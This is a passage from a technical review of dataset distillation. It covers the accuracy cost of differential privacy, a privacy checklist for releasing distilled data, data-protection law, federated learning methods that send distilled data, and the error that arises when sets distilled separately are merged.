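### The accuracy cost of a guarantee

These are CIFAR-10 accuracies with 50 images per class. Where $\delta$ is reported, it is $10^{-5}$. The DP-KIP and Dosser figures come from Zheng and colleagues, and the rest come from Shi and colleagues.

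| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DP-KIP | 9.5% | – |
| PSG | 35.9% | 47.2% |
| NDPDC | 42.6% | 53.9% |
| Dosser | 52.3% | 61.0% |
| DP-GenG | 56.9% | 65.5% |
| Distribution matching, no guarantee | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Full data, no guarantee | 84.8% | 84.8% |

DP-KIP did no better than guessing at this size, and reached 16.8% at 10 images per class. DP-GenG has closed much of the gap to ordinary distribution matching and is slightly ahead at $\epsilon=10$, helped by public data that the older method lacks. At $\epsilon=1$ it is still 28 points below the full data. On CIFAR-100, with only 500 real images per class, DP-GenG reached 25.9% at $\epsilon=1$ and 32.3% at $\epsilon=10$, against 56.2% for the full data. On the celebrity faces, a two-way classification task with many images per class, it reached 82.1% and 85.7% at the same two values of $\epsilon$, against 95.6%. Digits are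 easy enough to classify that the noise hardly matters, and Dosser reached 96.7% on MNIST at $\epsilon=1$.

Shi and colleagues used LiRA, a membership inference attack, on networks trained on DP-GenG's distilled sets. LiRA identified 0.10% of members at $\epsilon=1$ and 0.14% at $\epsilon=10$, compared with 0.82% for ordinary distribution matching. PSG and NDPDC scored about the same as DP-GenG, as expected given their equal privacy budgets.

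A hospital that needs only one classifier would do better to train it with DP-SGD and publish the network, which would be more accurate than one trained on a distilled set with the same privacy guarantee. By 2022 DP-SGD had reached 64% to 66% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=2$, about what the best distilled set gives at $\epsilon=10$. A distilled set is the better choice when other people will train many networks of their own, because each further DP-SGD run on the real data uses up more of the privacy budget.

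Public data help less in specialized fields. A generator trained on web photographs can produce images of cats and trucks, but perhaps not of an unusual kind of scan. Zheng and colleagues expect their method to perform worse where the private data are few and specialized. They suggest training a differentially private generator on the scans themselves, which uses part of the privacy budget.

The stated $\epsilon$ also covers only what the accounting includes. *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* (2026) condenses medical records for models that don't allow backpropagation, so it estimates each gradient by making small changes and measuring the effect. It then clips the gradient and adds noise. But it chooses the noise level separately for each synthetic example to keep the signal at least as strong as the noise. Standard accounting assumes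 the noise level doesn't depend on the data, and a level that follows the signal can itself reveal something about the patients. Tuning settings on private validation images causes a similar, usually smaller, problem.

### A release checklist

- Decide whether to protect a single image or a whole person, and state $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ for that unit.
- Never start from private records. Use noise, public images or images from a differentially private generator. This rules out RDED and FADRM, which leave real pixels in the set.
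- Treat soft labels as private data, since their teacher trained on the records. In Zhao and Zhang's tests of data-free model distillation, a student that saw only synthetic images and a teacher's outputs still exposed 43% of the mislabelled records. Use hard labels, or train the teacher with differential privacy. Don't publish an unprotected teacher to save storing the labels.
- Count the real records behind each class. Merge or drop classes that contain only a few people.
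- Plant mislabelled or unusual records in a trial run and measure how many an attack catches at 0.1% false accusations. Attack the distilled images as well as networks trained on them, and take members and non-members from the same source.
- Put each synthetic image next to the real records it most resembles and look at them. A low attack score didn't stop MTT from publishing recognizable photographs.
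- List everything that the privacy accounting leaves out, such as tuning on private data, early stopping and noise levels that depend on the data.
- Guard against hidden backdoors, which make a network behave normally until an input contains a secret trigger. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Compression to Accountability*, report that attackers can plant them in distilled sets without access to the raw data. The same paper adds harmless marks to a finished set, sometimes within ten seconds, to trace which recipient leaked it. Since anyone can alter a copy, publish a checksum so that recipients can confirm they have the original. Recipients should also test trained networks on their own data.
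- Assume that the release is permanent. Nobody can recall a distilled set once other people have copied it, and later attacks will be stronger.

### When synthetic data count as anonymous

Data-protection law gives synthetic data no automatic exemption. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are anonymous if nobody can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and technology required. In 2014 the EU's data-protection authorities named three risks to check: singling out a person, linking records about the same person, and inferring information about someone. In December 2024 their successor body, the European Data Protection Board, similarly said that a trained AI model can be considered anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. The Board listed membership inference and reconstruction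 among the attacks to test.

A set of lightly altered patient scans would fail the singling-out test. The case for anonymity is much stronger for a set made with a small $\epsilon$, although neither document gives a sufficient value. Distilling the scans is a use of personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis for that step even if the result is anonymous.

In the United States, HIPAA's privacy rule lets a hospital treat health data as de-identified if a qualified expert determines that the risk of identifying a patient is very small, or if the hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names and full-face photographs. A synthetic scan may contain none of these identifiers and still be a close copy of a real scan, so the expert's assessment is the more meaningful check for a distilled set.

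## Sending distilled data between servers

In ordinary distributed training, every machine holds a copy of the network and computes a gradient on its own share of each batch. The machines then average their gradients and take the same step. A gradient has one number for every weight, so the standard ConvNet, with 320,010 weights at four bytes each, produces a 1.28 MB message at every step. Over 20,000 steps, each machine sends about 26 GB, which is manageable inside a data centre but difficult over a phone connection.

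Federated learning exchanges messages less often. In the usual algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), a server coordinates the parties that hold the data (the clients), and each round has three steps:

1. The server sends the current weights to some or all of the clients.
2. Each client trains the network on its own data, often for several epochs, and sends back the new weights.
3. The server averages the weights, giving client $k$ a share in proportion to its number of examples $n_k$:

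$$\theta_{r+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_{r+1}^{(k)}$$

Zhou, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Distilled One-Shot Federated Learning*, give the total traffic over $T$ rounds as

$$N\,C\,\Theta\,(2T-1)$$

numbers, where $N$ is the number of clients, $C$ the fraction that take part in each round and $\Theta$ the number of weights. Each round has a download and an upload. The formula subtracts one because the starting weights are random, so the server can send a short seed from which every client generates them. With ten clients, all taking part, and 100 rounds of the ConvNet, the total is 637 million numbers, or 2.5 GB.

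### Counting the bytes

A distilled set could replace some of these uploads. The table shows what one of ten clients would send if they split CIFAR-10 evenly.

| What one client sends | Size |
|---|---|
| ConvNet weights, once | 1.28 MB |
| Distilled set, 10 images per class, 4 bytes per number | 1.23 MB |
| Distilled set, 10 images per class, 1 byte per number | 0.31 MB |
| ConvNet weights, 100 rounds | 128 MB |
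| ResNet-18 weights (about 11 million), once | 45 MB |
| ResNet-18 weights, 100 rounds | 4.5 GB |
| All 5,000 of the client's real images, uncompressed | 15 MB |

Sending the distilled set uses almost as much data as uploading the ConvNet once. Storing each pixel in one byte makes the set four times smaller, but the client could also round each of the network's weights to one byte. The saving is large compared with 100 rounds of uploads. It is also large for a bigger network, because the size of a distilled set doesn't depend on the size of the network.

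But the client's entire set of raw images takes only 15 MB, the same as twelve uploads of the ConvNet or a third of one upload of ResNet-18. If the client may share its images, it should send them once and let the server train on them. Distilling therefore often makes sense only when a rule bars the raw data from leaving the client, and the distilled set must then also meet the privacy standards of the previous section.

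### Distilling once and uploading once

Zhou and colleagues' method, DOSFL, uses a single round of communication. The server sends every client the same seed, so they all start from the same weights. Each client distils its own data by unrolling training from those weights, as Wang and colleagues did in 2018, and uploads the learned images, soft labels and learning rates. The server then trains on every client's first batch, then every client's second batch, and so on.

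For MNIST, each client sends 30 batches of ten images. Each image has 784 pixels plus 11 numbers for its label and learning rate, so the upload is 238,500 numbers. The LeNet that the server trains has 61,706 weights. The upload is nearly four times that size, so DOSFL saves traffic only if FedAvg needs many rounds.

The team compared the two methods at equal traffic, which for MNIST is about 20 rounds of FedAvg with a tenth of the clients training in each. Each client held at most four of the ten digits. With 100 clients, FedAvg reached 95.3% accuracy and DOSFL 76.6%. With ten clients, FedAvg reached 44.0% and DOSFL 78.8%. FedAvg did worse with ten clients because only one trained in each round. The DOSFL figures are the best of five runs, so they overstate its typical accuracy.

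DOSFL saves more communication when the network is larger. To classify the sentiment of tweets, each client sends five synthetic sentences as word vectors, or about 100,000 numbers. That is 131 times smaller than one upload of the 13-million-weight transformer used for comparison.

Without any additions, DOSFL reached 94.0% accuracy on MNIST when ten clients each held a random sample of all the digits, but only 51.6% when each held images of only a few digits. Each client optimizes its images for the shared starting weights, but the first client's images change those weights before the server uses the second client's. Adding random noise to the starting weights during distillation makes the images more robust to such changes, and raised accuracy on uneven data to 77.7%. Zhou and colleagues also tried having clients distil one after another, each for the weights that the previous client's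 images had produced. Accuracy was then almost 99% with evenly mixed data, but only about 80% with uneven data.

The dependence on known weights also makes the images hard for an eavesdropper to use. In DOSFL's tests, attackers who guessed the starting weights mostly got less than 50% accuracy. *SecDD* (Sucholutsky and Schonlau, 2020) uses this property to train a single remote network over an open channel. The method deliberately overfits the synthetic images to one network and one set of starting weights. Ten images that look like noise trained the intended network to over 95% accuracy on MNIST, though the paper describes its experiments as exploratory. Ordinary encryption also stops eavesdroppers and works equally well on weights, so secrecy in transit is a weak reason to distil. Neither DOSFL nor SecDD hides anything from the server, which knows the starting weights.

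### Sending compressed codes instead of pixels

For larger photographs, even a few images per class take up a lot of space. Zhang, Liu and Wang (2024), in *One-shot Federated Learning via Synthetic Distiller-Distillate Communication*, shrink them with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that turns an image into a short code, like the latents of diffusion models, and back. Their method, FedSD2C, works as follows:

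1. The server gives every client the pretrained autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion.
2. Each client trains a classifier on its own data and uses it to choose informative crops of its images, much as RDED does.
3. The client disguises each crop by mixing part of its frequency content with that of another image or noise. This changes colours and textures but keeps outlines.
4. It encodes the disguised crops and adjusts the codes for 50 steps, until the decoded images have nearly the same features as the original crops.
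5. It uploads the codes with soft labels from its classifier, and the server decodes them and trains on the result.

On Tiny ImageNet with ten clients and very uneven data, the upload was 2.1 MB, compared with 44 MB for a ResNet-18. The server's ResNet-18 reached 26.8% accuracy. The best competing one-round method, in which clients upload whole networks, reached 10.3%, and training on all clients' pooled data reached 62.0%.

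On ImageNette, accuracy fell from 90.0% with the pooled data to 60.5% when sending the real crops, 51.8% when sending codes without the disguise, and 47.5% when sending disguised codes. The disguise protects less than it seems to. A membership inference attack on the most exposed records identified 20.1% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 22.8% when clients shared their networks.

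The 2.1 MB does not include the autoencoder, which has about 84 million weights and takes up about 330 MB. That is as much as seven or eight uploads of a ResNet-18, although clients can reuse the autoencoder for later tasks. Soft labels also add to the size. The autoencoder reduces a 64-by-64 image to 256 numbers, and the soft label for 200 classes adds 200 more.

### Synthetic data that stands for one update

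Another group of methods keeps the rounds of FedAvg and compresses each upload. The client trains as usual but sends a few synthetic examples instead of its new weights, and the server uses them to approximately reconstruct the update. The client and server hold the same global weights, so the examples only have to approximate the update from those weights.

In Hu, Goetz and colleagues' *FedSynth* (2022), the client learns synthetic batches by unrolling a few training steps from the global weights. The server repeats the same steps to recover the client's network. As in the 2018 experiments, many small batches work much better than one large one. On handwritten characters from 1,000 clients, one batch of ten synthetic images gave 11.9% accuracy, and ten batches of one image gave 56.5%.

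FedSynth's results give little reason to prefer synthetic data to random masking, the usual low-compute alternative, which sends a random selection of the numbers in the update. On the same characters, uncompressed FedAvg reached 69.3%. With uploads 5.8 times smaller, FedSynth scored 68.6% and masking scored 68.2%. At 11.6 times smaller, masking scored 67.3% and FedSynth scored 63.3%. Masking also scored higher on MNIST at the stronger compression, though by only 0.3 points when FedSynth learned its labels too. On predicting the next word in Reddit posts, uploads only 1.3 times smaller cut accuracy from 14.2% to 8.9% with FedSynth and 8.2% with masking.

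Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Communication-efficient Federated Learning with Single-Step Synthetic Features Compressor for Faster Convergence*, found that FedSynth broke down when they compressed the uploads 250 times, reaching 13.6% on MNIST. Gradients grew as they passed back through the unrolled steps, the same instability that Feng and colleagues found in long unrolling. Their own method, 3SFC, uses only one step. Let $g$ be the update that the client wants to send, and let $h$ be the gradient of a synthetic image at the global weights. The client changes the image until $h$ points as nearly as possible in the direction of $g$, and then computes the best scale:

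$$s=\frac{g\cdot h}{\|h\|^2}$$

The client sends the image, its label and $s$, and the server computes $s\,h$. If $g$ is $(3,4)$ and the best image gives $h=(1,1)$, then $s$ is 3.5, the server receives $(3.5,3.5)$, and the error is $(-0.5,0.5)$. The client adds this error to its next update, so that information lost in one round can reach the server later. Without this correction, called error feedback, accuracy on MNIST fell from 88.8% to 45.8%.

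### Against plain gradient compression

An update to the small network that Zhou and colleagues trained contains 199,210 numbers. They replaced it with one MNIST image, its label and a scale, which together take 795 numbers, so the upload is 250 times smaller. They compared this with three standard ways to compress an update. SignSGD keeps only the sign of each number, which takes one bit instead of 32. DGC sends only the largest numbers. STC combines the two ideas. The table shows accuracy with ten clients after 200 rounds, with the compression factor in brackets.

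| Method | MNIST, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, uncompressed | 90.2% | 47.6% |
| signSGD | 86.9% (32×) | 36.9% (32×) |
| STC | 88.5% (32×) | 40.1% (32×) |
| DGC | 86.6% (250×) | 21.1% (3,571×) |
| 3SFC, one image | 88.8% (250×) | 25.7% (3,571×) |
| 3SFC, four images | 89.6% (62.5×) | 39.5% (893×) |

The synthetic image carried more useful information than the largest entries of the update at the same size. With four images, 3SFC nearly matched STC on CIFAR-10 while sending 1/28 as much data. This is the best evidence that synthetic data can compress updates.

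The networks were poorly trained, however. The uncompressed ResNet reached 47.6% on CIFAR-10, about half of what the same kind of network reaches on pooled data, so the comparison covers only the early part of training. Extreme compression, to one image per round, cut the ResNet's accuracy by 22 points. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier data-centre work in which sending only the largest gradient entries, with error feedback, cut the traffic for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 99.6% at nearly the same accuracy. That method is simpler than sending synthetic data, so it is worth trying first.

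*E-3SFC*, an extended version by Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), also compresses downloads from the server this way and uses more of the traffic budget in early rounds, when updates matter most. They report up to 13.4% better accuracy than competing methods with 111.6 times less communication. The potential saving grows with the size of the network. A 224-by-224 image has about 150,000 numbers, while the gradient of the vision transformer ViT-L/16 has 304 million. But one image can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible gradients of that size, so the reconstructed update is usually a rough approximation.

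### A new distilled set every round

*FedDM* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sends more data per round and makes more use of it. An update gives the server only the weights where one client's training ended, whereas a distilled set lets the server compute that client's approximate loss at any nearby weights. The server can then look for weights that suit all the clients at once.

In each round, every client downloads the global weights, adds small random changes to them, and adjusts its synthetic images so that, for each class, their average features and outputs match those of its real images. The server trains on all the clients' synthetic images together, keeping the weights within a fixed distance of where they started. It then sends out the new weights, and the clients distil again because the old images were matched to the real data only near the previous weights.

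The test used the ConvNet on CIFAR-10, with ten clients, 20 rounds and ten images per class. Researchers simulate data split unevenly among clients with a parameter $\alpha$, and a smaller $\alpha$ leaves each client with fewer classes. Clients send images only for the classes they hold, so a more uneven split also makes the uploads smaller.

| α | Average classes per client | Upload as a share of the ConvNet's weights | FedDM | Best method that averages weights |
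|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 84% | 69.7% | 66.1% |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 42% | 67.4% | 61.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 14% | 63.8% | 40.3% |

The last entry excludes the 57.3% listed for FedAvg at $\alpha=0.01$, which is probably a copying mistake because the paper gives the same number and error bar at $\alpha=0.1$. Even if it is correct, FedDM leads by more than six points. Averaging works badly when clients hold different classes, because each client's training pulls the weights towards its own classes. Pooling synthetic images gives the server something close to a balanced dataset.

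FedDM saves less traffic than these results suggest. At $\alpha=0.5$, a client sends about 21 MB over 20 rounds at four bytes per number, more than the 15 MB of raw images it holds on average. On CIFAR-100, with five images per class, the uploads are twice as large as the ConvNet's weights. With a ResNet-18, the distilled upload is about 40 times smaller than the weights, but the server still sends every client 45 MB of new weights each round, so distillation only halves the total traffic.

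In FedDM, distilling the images adds little to accuracy. The server's model reached 69.6% accuracy with synthetic images and 68.7% when clients sent the same number of real images instead. Most of FedDM's advantage over averaging therefore comes from the server having images to train on. The synthetic images start as copies of real ones, which was the main source of leaks in the privacy tests.

### Building one distilled set together

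The clients can also cooperate to make a single distilled set. *DistDD* (Wang and Wang, 2024) runs gradient matching across clients. In each of 500 rounds, the server sends out the network's weights, and each participating client returns one average gradient per class. The server adds up the gradients and adjusts its synthetic images so that their gradients match the total. The server can then use the finished set to tune learning rates or compare network designs without contacting the clients again.

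Making the distilled set takes a lot of traffic. With ten classes, a client sends ten gradients per round, or 12.8 MB for the standard ConvNet. In the default experiment, 20 clients share the data and half take part in each round, so each client would upload about 3.2 GB, although its own CIFAR-10 images take up less than 8 MB. FedAvg would upload a tenth as much over the same number of rounds. By this count, DistDD saves traffic only if the server would otherwise repeat the whole federated training more than ten times. Wang and Wang measured time instead. They found that the two approaches took about equally long for a single architecture search and that DistDD was faster for repeated searches.

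On CIFAR-10 with 100 images per class, DistDD reached 78.2% accuracy with fairly even data and 57.3% with very uneven data, compared with 86.3% and 65.9% for FedAvg. These figures need some caution because Wang and Wang report 80.7% for gradient matching on the pooled data, while Guo and colleagues list only 76.6% for it with ten times as many images.

The server can distil the data without the clients' help. The 2023 review by Yu and colleagues describes a method by Pi and others that runs a few ordinary rounds of federated learning and saves the global weights after each. The server uses these weights as an expert trajectory, distils a synthetic set so that training on it follows a similar path, and finishes the training alone. This adds no work for the clients, but any errors in the early rounds pass into the synthetic set.

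### What the secure variants protect

In *Secure Federated Data Distillation*, Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and colleagues (2025) exchange synthetic images instead of gradients. The server sends random synthetic images to the clients, each client improves them by gradient matching, using its own data and a private network, and the server averages the clients' versions and repeats the process. With five clients holding similar data, this worked nearly as well as distilling the pooled data. On CIFAR-10 at ten images per class, accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 44.3% for pooled data. The largest drop in accuracy was 4.6 points, on a traffic-sign dataset at 50 images per class. The team didn't test clients with different kinds of data.

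The design protects against a server that follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should. Such a server sees how each client changed the synthetic images. It can invent a batch of "real" images, simulate the client's update, and adjust the batch until the simulated change matches the observed one. To defend against this, the client moves part of each label's probability to a few randomly chosen wrong classes, without telling the server which ones. This raised the average squared error of the reconstructed images from 0.80 to 1.92 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.245 to 1.575 on MNIST. Accuracy changed by about a point at most.

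For images normalized in the usual way, guessing a blank grey image gives an error of about 1, so the attack on CIFAR-10 was already weak without the defence. On MNIST, the defence stopped a fairly successful attack. The team calls its method label differential privacy, but its $\epsilon$ is the share of probability that the client moves. This $\epsilon$ differs from the one in the previous section and gives no guarantee about what the finished set reveals.

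Arazzi and colleagues also tested a backdoor attack on the distilled set, with the attacker controlling just under half of the clients. The attack still worked with three clients in total. With ten, its success rate fell considerably on CIFAR-10 and the traffic-sign dataset, because averaging dilutes each client's changes. Averaging would therefore give little protection to a federation of three or four hospitals.

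### What the clients pay

Distilling reduces the data a client sends but increases the computation it does. The table compares each upload in the experiments above with one upload of the neural network's weights.

| Method | Size of one upload | Uploads per client | Extra work for the client | Networks that can train on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOSFL, MNIST | 3.9 times larger | 1 | unrolls training, 2–3 minutes on a server GPU | same design and starting weights |
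| FedSynth, characters | 5.8 times smaller | one per round | unrolls training in every round | the current global network |
| 3SFC, MNIST | 250 times smaller | 200 | fits one image in every round | the current global network |
| FedDM, CIFAR-10 | 1.2 times smaller | 20 | 1,000 image updates in every round | networks close to the current one |
| FedSD2C, Tiny ImageNet | 21 times smaller | 1 | trains a classifier, then 0.4 seconds per image | any, in principle |
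| DistDD, CIFAR-10 | 10 times larger | about 250 | one gradient per class in every round | any, in principle |

In FedDM, each image update uses up to 256 real images from every class, so a client passes as many as 2.2 million images through the network in one round. Ordinary local training for 10 to 20 epochs on 5,000 images passes 50,000 to 100,000, although it also needs backward passes for them. On a battery-powered phone, FedDM's computation could be a worse burden than the upload. FedSD2C takes 0.4 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, which is over an hour for a client with 50 images in each of 200 classes.

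### Phones, hospitals and data centres

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the connection speed. Uploading a ResNet-18 takes about 36 seconds at 10 megabits per second, a plausible speed for a phone, and less than 4 milliseconds over a 100-gigabit link in a data centre. Fitting even one synthetic image takes several passes through the network, so inside a data centre it would usually take longer than sending the full gradient. The machines there can also normally read the same training data, so they don't need to send each other distilled versions of it.

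None of these papers reports a deployment between data-centre machines or across real phones. The teams simulated their clients, usually by splitting a public dataset on one or a few GPUs. FedSynth and FedSD2C used the most realistic splits. FedSynth kept each person's handwriting or Reddit posts together, and FedSD2C included a collection of photographs already divided by client. Zhou and colleagues think one-round distillation suits groups of 2 to 100 organizations with their own GPUs, such as hospitals or companies. Those organizations usually have fast connections, so their main reason to use it would be that they can't share the raw data.

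## Combining sets distilled by different parties

Several hospitals might each distil their own scans and publish the results, and a researcher might then train a network on all the sets together. The researcher hopes the combined sets work as well as one set distilled from the pooled scans, which nobody can make because the hospitals can't share their scans. One-round federated methods such as DOSFL rely on the same hope. Papers almost always test distilled sets one at a time, which doesn't show whether combined sets work that well.

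*The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation* (Li, Ogawa and Haseyama, 2026) proves that the union of the hospitals' distilled sets can fall short even when every hospital distils its own data perfectly and a perfect joint set of the same total size exists.

### Two perfect sets that miss when combined

In a simple example, a model has one weight $\theta$ and two hospitals have equal amounts of data. Each hospital's loss is a parabola, $\frac{a}{2}(\theta-u)^2$. The best weight $u$ is the same for both, but the curvature $a$ is 1 at hospital A and 3 at hospital B. With a learning rate of 0.1, each training step multiplies the distance from $u$ by $1-0.1a$.

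Each hospital wants one step on its synthetic data to have the same effect as two steps on its real data, so its synthetic curvature $s$ must satisfy $1-0.1s=(1-0.1a)^2$.

| Data | Real curvature | Distance left after two real steps | Synthetic curvature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 1.9 |
| Hospital B | 3 | 0.7² = 0.49 | 5.1 |
| Pooled | 2 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 3.6 |

One step on a synthetic set matches two steps on real data of curvature $a$ when the synthetic curvature is $s = 2a - 0.1a^2$. If two parties' data have curvatures 1 and 3, the merged set has the average of their synthetic curvatures, 3.5, but matching the pooled data requires 3.6. One step on the merged set therefore leaves 0.65 of the initial distance, while two steps on the pooled data leave 0.64. The squared term causes the mismatch because the average of 1² and 3² is 5, while the square of the average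 curvature is 4.

Further training closes the gap here because the best weight is the same for both hospitals. It doesn't close the gap if their best weights differ. Suppose the best weight is 0 for A and 4 for B. The pooled loss is lowest at 3, but the merged set's loss is lowest at about 2.91, so a gap remains however long the researcher trains.

### The general law

With many weights, write party $i$'s loss as $\frac12\theta^\top H_i\theta-b_i^\top\theta$ plus a constant. Its Hessian $H_i$ holds the curvatures, $\alpha_i$ is its share of the real data, and a bar marks the average over parties with those shares. If every party squeezes two steps into one exactly, then

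$$\theta^{\text{merged}}-\theta^{\text{pooled}}=\eta^2\,(V\theta_0-w)$$

$$V=\sum_i\alpha_i(H_i-\bar H)^2,\qquad w=\sum_i\alpha_iH_ib_i-\bar H\,\bar b$$

$V$ is the variance of the curvatures between parties. In the example it is 1, so weights that start one unit from $u$ end 0.01 away from where they should. With random starting weights that vary in every direction, the error vanishes only if all parties have the same Hessian. In linear regression the Hessian depends on the inputs but not the labels, so two hospitals with statistically identical scans could merge exact sets without error even if their doctors labelled the scans differently.

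Compressing more steps into one makes the mismatch worse. At small learning rates the curvature shortfall grows as $p(p-1)/2$ for $p$ steps, so ten-to-one compression is about 45 times as bad as two-to-one. Li and colleagues also show that a compression rule works for every possible merge only if it preserves averages. Totals meet this condition, since the total for two hospitals is the sum of their totals. One of the remedies below relies on this.

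The law is exact only for quadratic losses and fixed-step gradient descent. To test how well it holds elsewhere, the team split CIFAR-10 in two, trained a ConvNet with a smooth activation function for two steps on each half, and compared the average of the two results with the result of two steps on all the data. At a small learning rate, the difference had the predicted direction, and the prediction was off by 2% to 4%. At 16 times that rate, the prediction was nearly twice the actual difference.

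### Learned sets and differing class mixes

In practice, distilled sets are never exact. Li and colleagues gave each of two parties part of CIFAR-10 and distilled each part by distribution matching, which matches average features. Each set had ten images for every class the party held. They compared the union of the two sets with a single set of the same total size distilled from all the data. The table gives the endpoint error in thousandths. This is the distance between the weights after one step on the synthetic set and the weights after two steps on all the real data. As in the federated experiments, a smaller $\alpha$ means the classes are split more unevenly between the parties.

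| Split between the two parties | Endpoint error, merged | Endpoint error, joint | Accuracy, merged | Accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 7.41 | 7.34 | 46.3% | 51.6% |
| α = 1 | 8.72 | 7.34 | 46.2% | 51.9% |
| α = 0.5 | 8.71 | 7.33 | 45.8% | 51.7% |
| α = 0.1 | 9.85 | 7.50 | 45.8% | 51.1% |
| Both parties hold all the data | 7.43 | 7.34 | 46.0% | 52.6% |

The merged set's extra endpoint error is almost zero when the classes are evenly mixed and grows as the mix becomes more uneven. SVHN and CIFAR-100 show the same pattern, with extra errors of about 1.5 and 0.6, respectively, at $\alpha=0.1$. These measurements use the best step size for each set. With one common step size, the extra error on CIFAR-10 was 8 to 18 times smaller, but still positive for every uneven mix.

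On CIFAR-10, merging lowers accuracy by 5 to 6 points whatever the class mix. Going from even classes to $\alpha=0.1$, the drop grows from 3.2 to 5.5 points on SVHN but shrinks from 5.0 to 3.9 on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-10 sets loses less, between 1.8 and 3.4 points. With five parties instead of two, the ConvNet's drop at $\alpha=0.1$ grew from 5.3 to 7.3 points.

### Imperfect sets can hide the structural error

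The merged set's endpoint error consists of the structural error that the law describes and the weighted average of the errors each party made in distilling its own data. When Li and colleagues optimized the images directly to match the two-step endpoint, they measured an averaged distillation error 13 to 24 times as large as the structural error at $\alpha=0.1$. Removing the structural error would have made almost no difference to those sets.

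With distribution matching, the two parts were of similar size and partly cancelled. In the one-weight example, if hospital A's set has curvature 2.0 instead of 1.9 and hospital B's has 5.2 instead of 5.1, both sets are wrong, but their average is 3.6, the correct value for the pooled data. So improving each set separately may not improve the merged set. In an early run at $\alpha=1$, weighting the classes by their real shares cut the error of the individual sets by 60% to 71% but left the merged set's error unchanged.

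### Why joint distillation stays ahead

Differences between the parties' data cannot fully explain the gap. In the last row of the table, both parties distilled all of CIFAR-10 with different random seeds, so the structural error is zero, yet the joint set still scored 6.6 points higher than the merged set. The merged set's 46.0% is also below the 48.9% that Zhao and Bilen reported for one set of half the size, though the two teams' recipes may differ.

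The merged sets probably do worse because their images are redundant. Each party tries to match the same class averages with ten images and has no reason to make images that complement the other party's. When Li and colleagues passed the images through a random network, each class's features covered 8.9 independent directions for the merged sets and 10.3 for the joint ones. At $\alpha=0.1$, the joint set's advantage was under a point with one image per class from each party, about five points with five or ten, and about two points with 20 or 50. This pattern also fits the redundancy explanation, since very small sets have little room to overlap and duplication does less harm in large ones.

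When the team continued distilling from the merged set on the full data for 2,000 rounds, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. Starting again from random real images for the same number of rounds gave accuracy 1.8 points above that of the merged set. Both approaches require access to all the data, which the hospitals can't give.

### Sharing seeds instead of weights

Distribution matching uses the real data only through average features, so parties can match the global averages without pooling their records. Holland, Thapa and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Collaborative Data Distillation*, do this in a single round with a method called CollabDM:

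1. The server sends each client a list of random seeds, one for each random feature network.
2. Each client distils its own data. For each seed it also computes the average features of a batch of real images from every class.
3. The client uploads its distilled images and the averages.
4. The server merges the images and then adjusts them until their average features match those of all the clients together.

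On CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class and $\alpha=0.1$, plain merging gave 52.9% accuracy and CollabDM gave 58.0%. Storing several small pictures in each image, as IDC does, raised CollabDM's accuracy to 63.9%. CollabDM's five-point gain over plain merging is about what Li and colleagues found for joint distillation, but some of it may come from the server's extra optimization, since the clients ran only 1,000 rounds instead of the usual 20,000. In a test with evenly mixed data and ten images per class, accuracy fell from 59% to 53% when the number of clients rose from 5 to 20.

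Each client sent at most 9 MB. If ten clients split CIFAR-10, each would hold only 15 MB of raw images, so the method saves little traffic at that scale. It also adds no noise to the averages, which puts the privacy of patients in very small classes at risk.

In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026), a server generates synthetic images from noisy totals of the clients' data. Every client runs its images through the same public autoencoder, which turns each one into a vector of 128 numbers. For each class, the client uploads the number of images, the sum of their vectors, and the sum of each vector's product with itself. A cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation reveals to the server only the sums over all clients. The server adds noise to these sums, fits a Gaussian distribution to each class, and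 decodes random samples from it into images.

Sums add exactly, so how the data are divided among clients makes no difference. On ImageNette, with $\epsilon=10$, accuracy was 62.2% at $\alpha=0.1$ and 62.5% when each client held only two classes. The accuracy of FedSD2C, which merges separately made sets without a privacy guarantee, fell from 57.2% to 35.8%. The upload was 327.5 KB for ten classes, after a one-time download of a 1.2 GB autoencoder.

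The method's accuracy fell to about 25% at $\epsilon=1$. The server sees the exact totals before it adds the noise, and the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the number of records in each class. With 1,000 synthetic images, accuracy was about 39%. The method needed 10,000, roughly the size of the real dataset, to reach 62%.

Other methods exchange information over several rounds. *An Aggregation-Free Federated Learning for Tackling Data Heterogeneity* (2024) uses a penalty to keep each client's synthetic images close to class statistics shared by its peers. *Meta Knowledge Condensation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhou and Yu, 2022) initializes each client's images with another client's set from the previous round. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.5$, its LeNet reached 47.3% accuracy, against 26.6% for federated averaging.

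### Reweighting the merged sets

The user of a merged set can change how much each part counts without changing any images. In the one-weight example, giving hospital A's part a 46.9% share instead of 50% brings the merged curvature to exactly 3.6. A model with two weights generally needs a different correction for each, so adjusting one share per hospital generally can't correct both.

Li and colleagues fitted a weight for every class in each party's set, at most twenty weights in total. This reduced the merged set's squared endpoint error by 15% to 25% at the uneven splits. Tuning the weights on the same starting point used for the test still removed only about half of the error. Accuracy at $\alpha=0.1$ went from 45.5% to 45.7%, which is within the noise.

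The fit also depends on where training on the pooled data would lead. The team could compute this because they had all the data. In a federation, each party would have to send two gradients for each of the 16 starting points, about 41 MB in total for the ConvNet, with no measurable gain in accuracy.

### Balancing the classes

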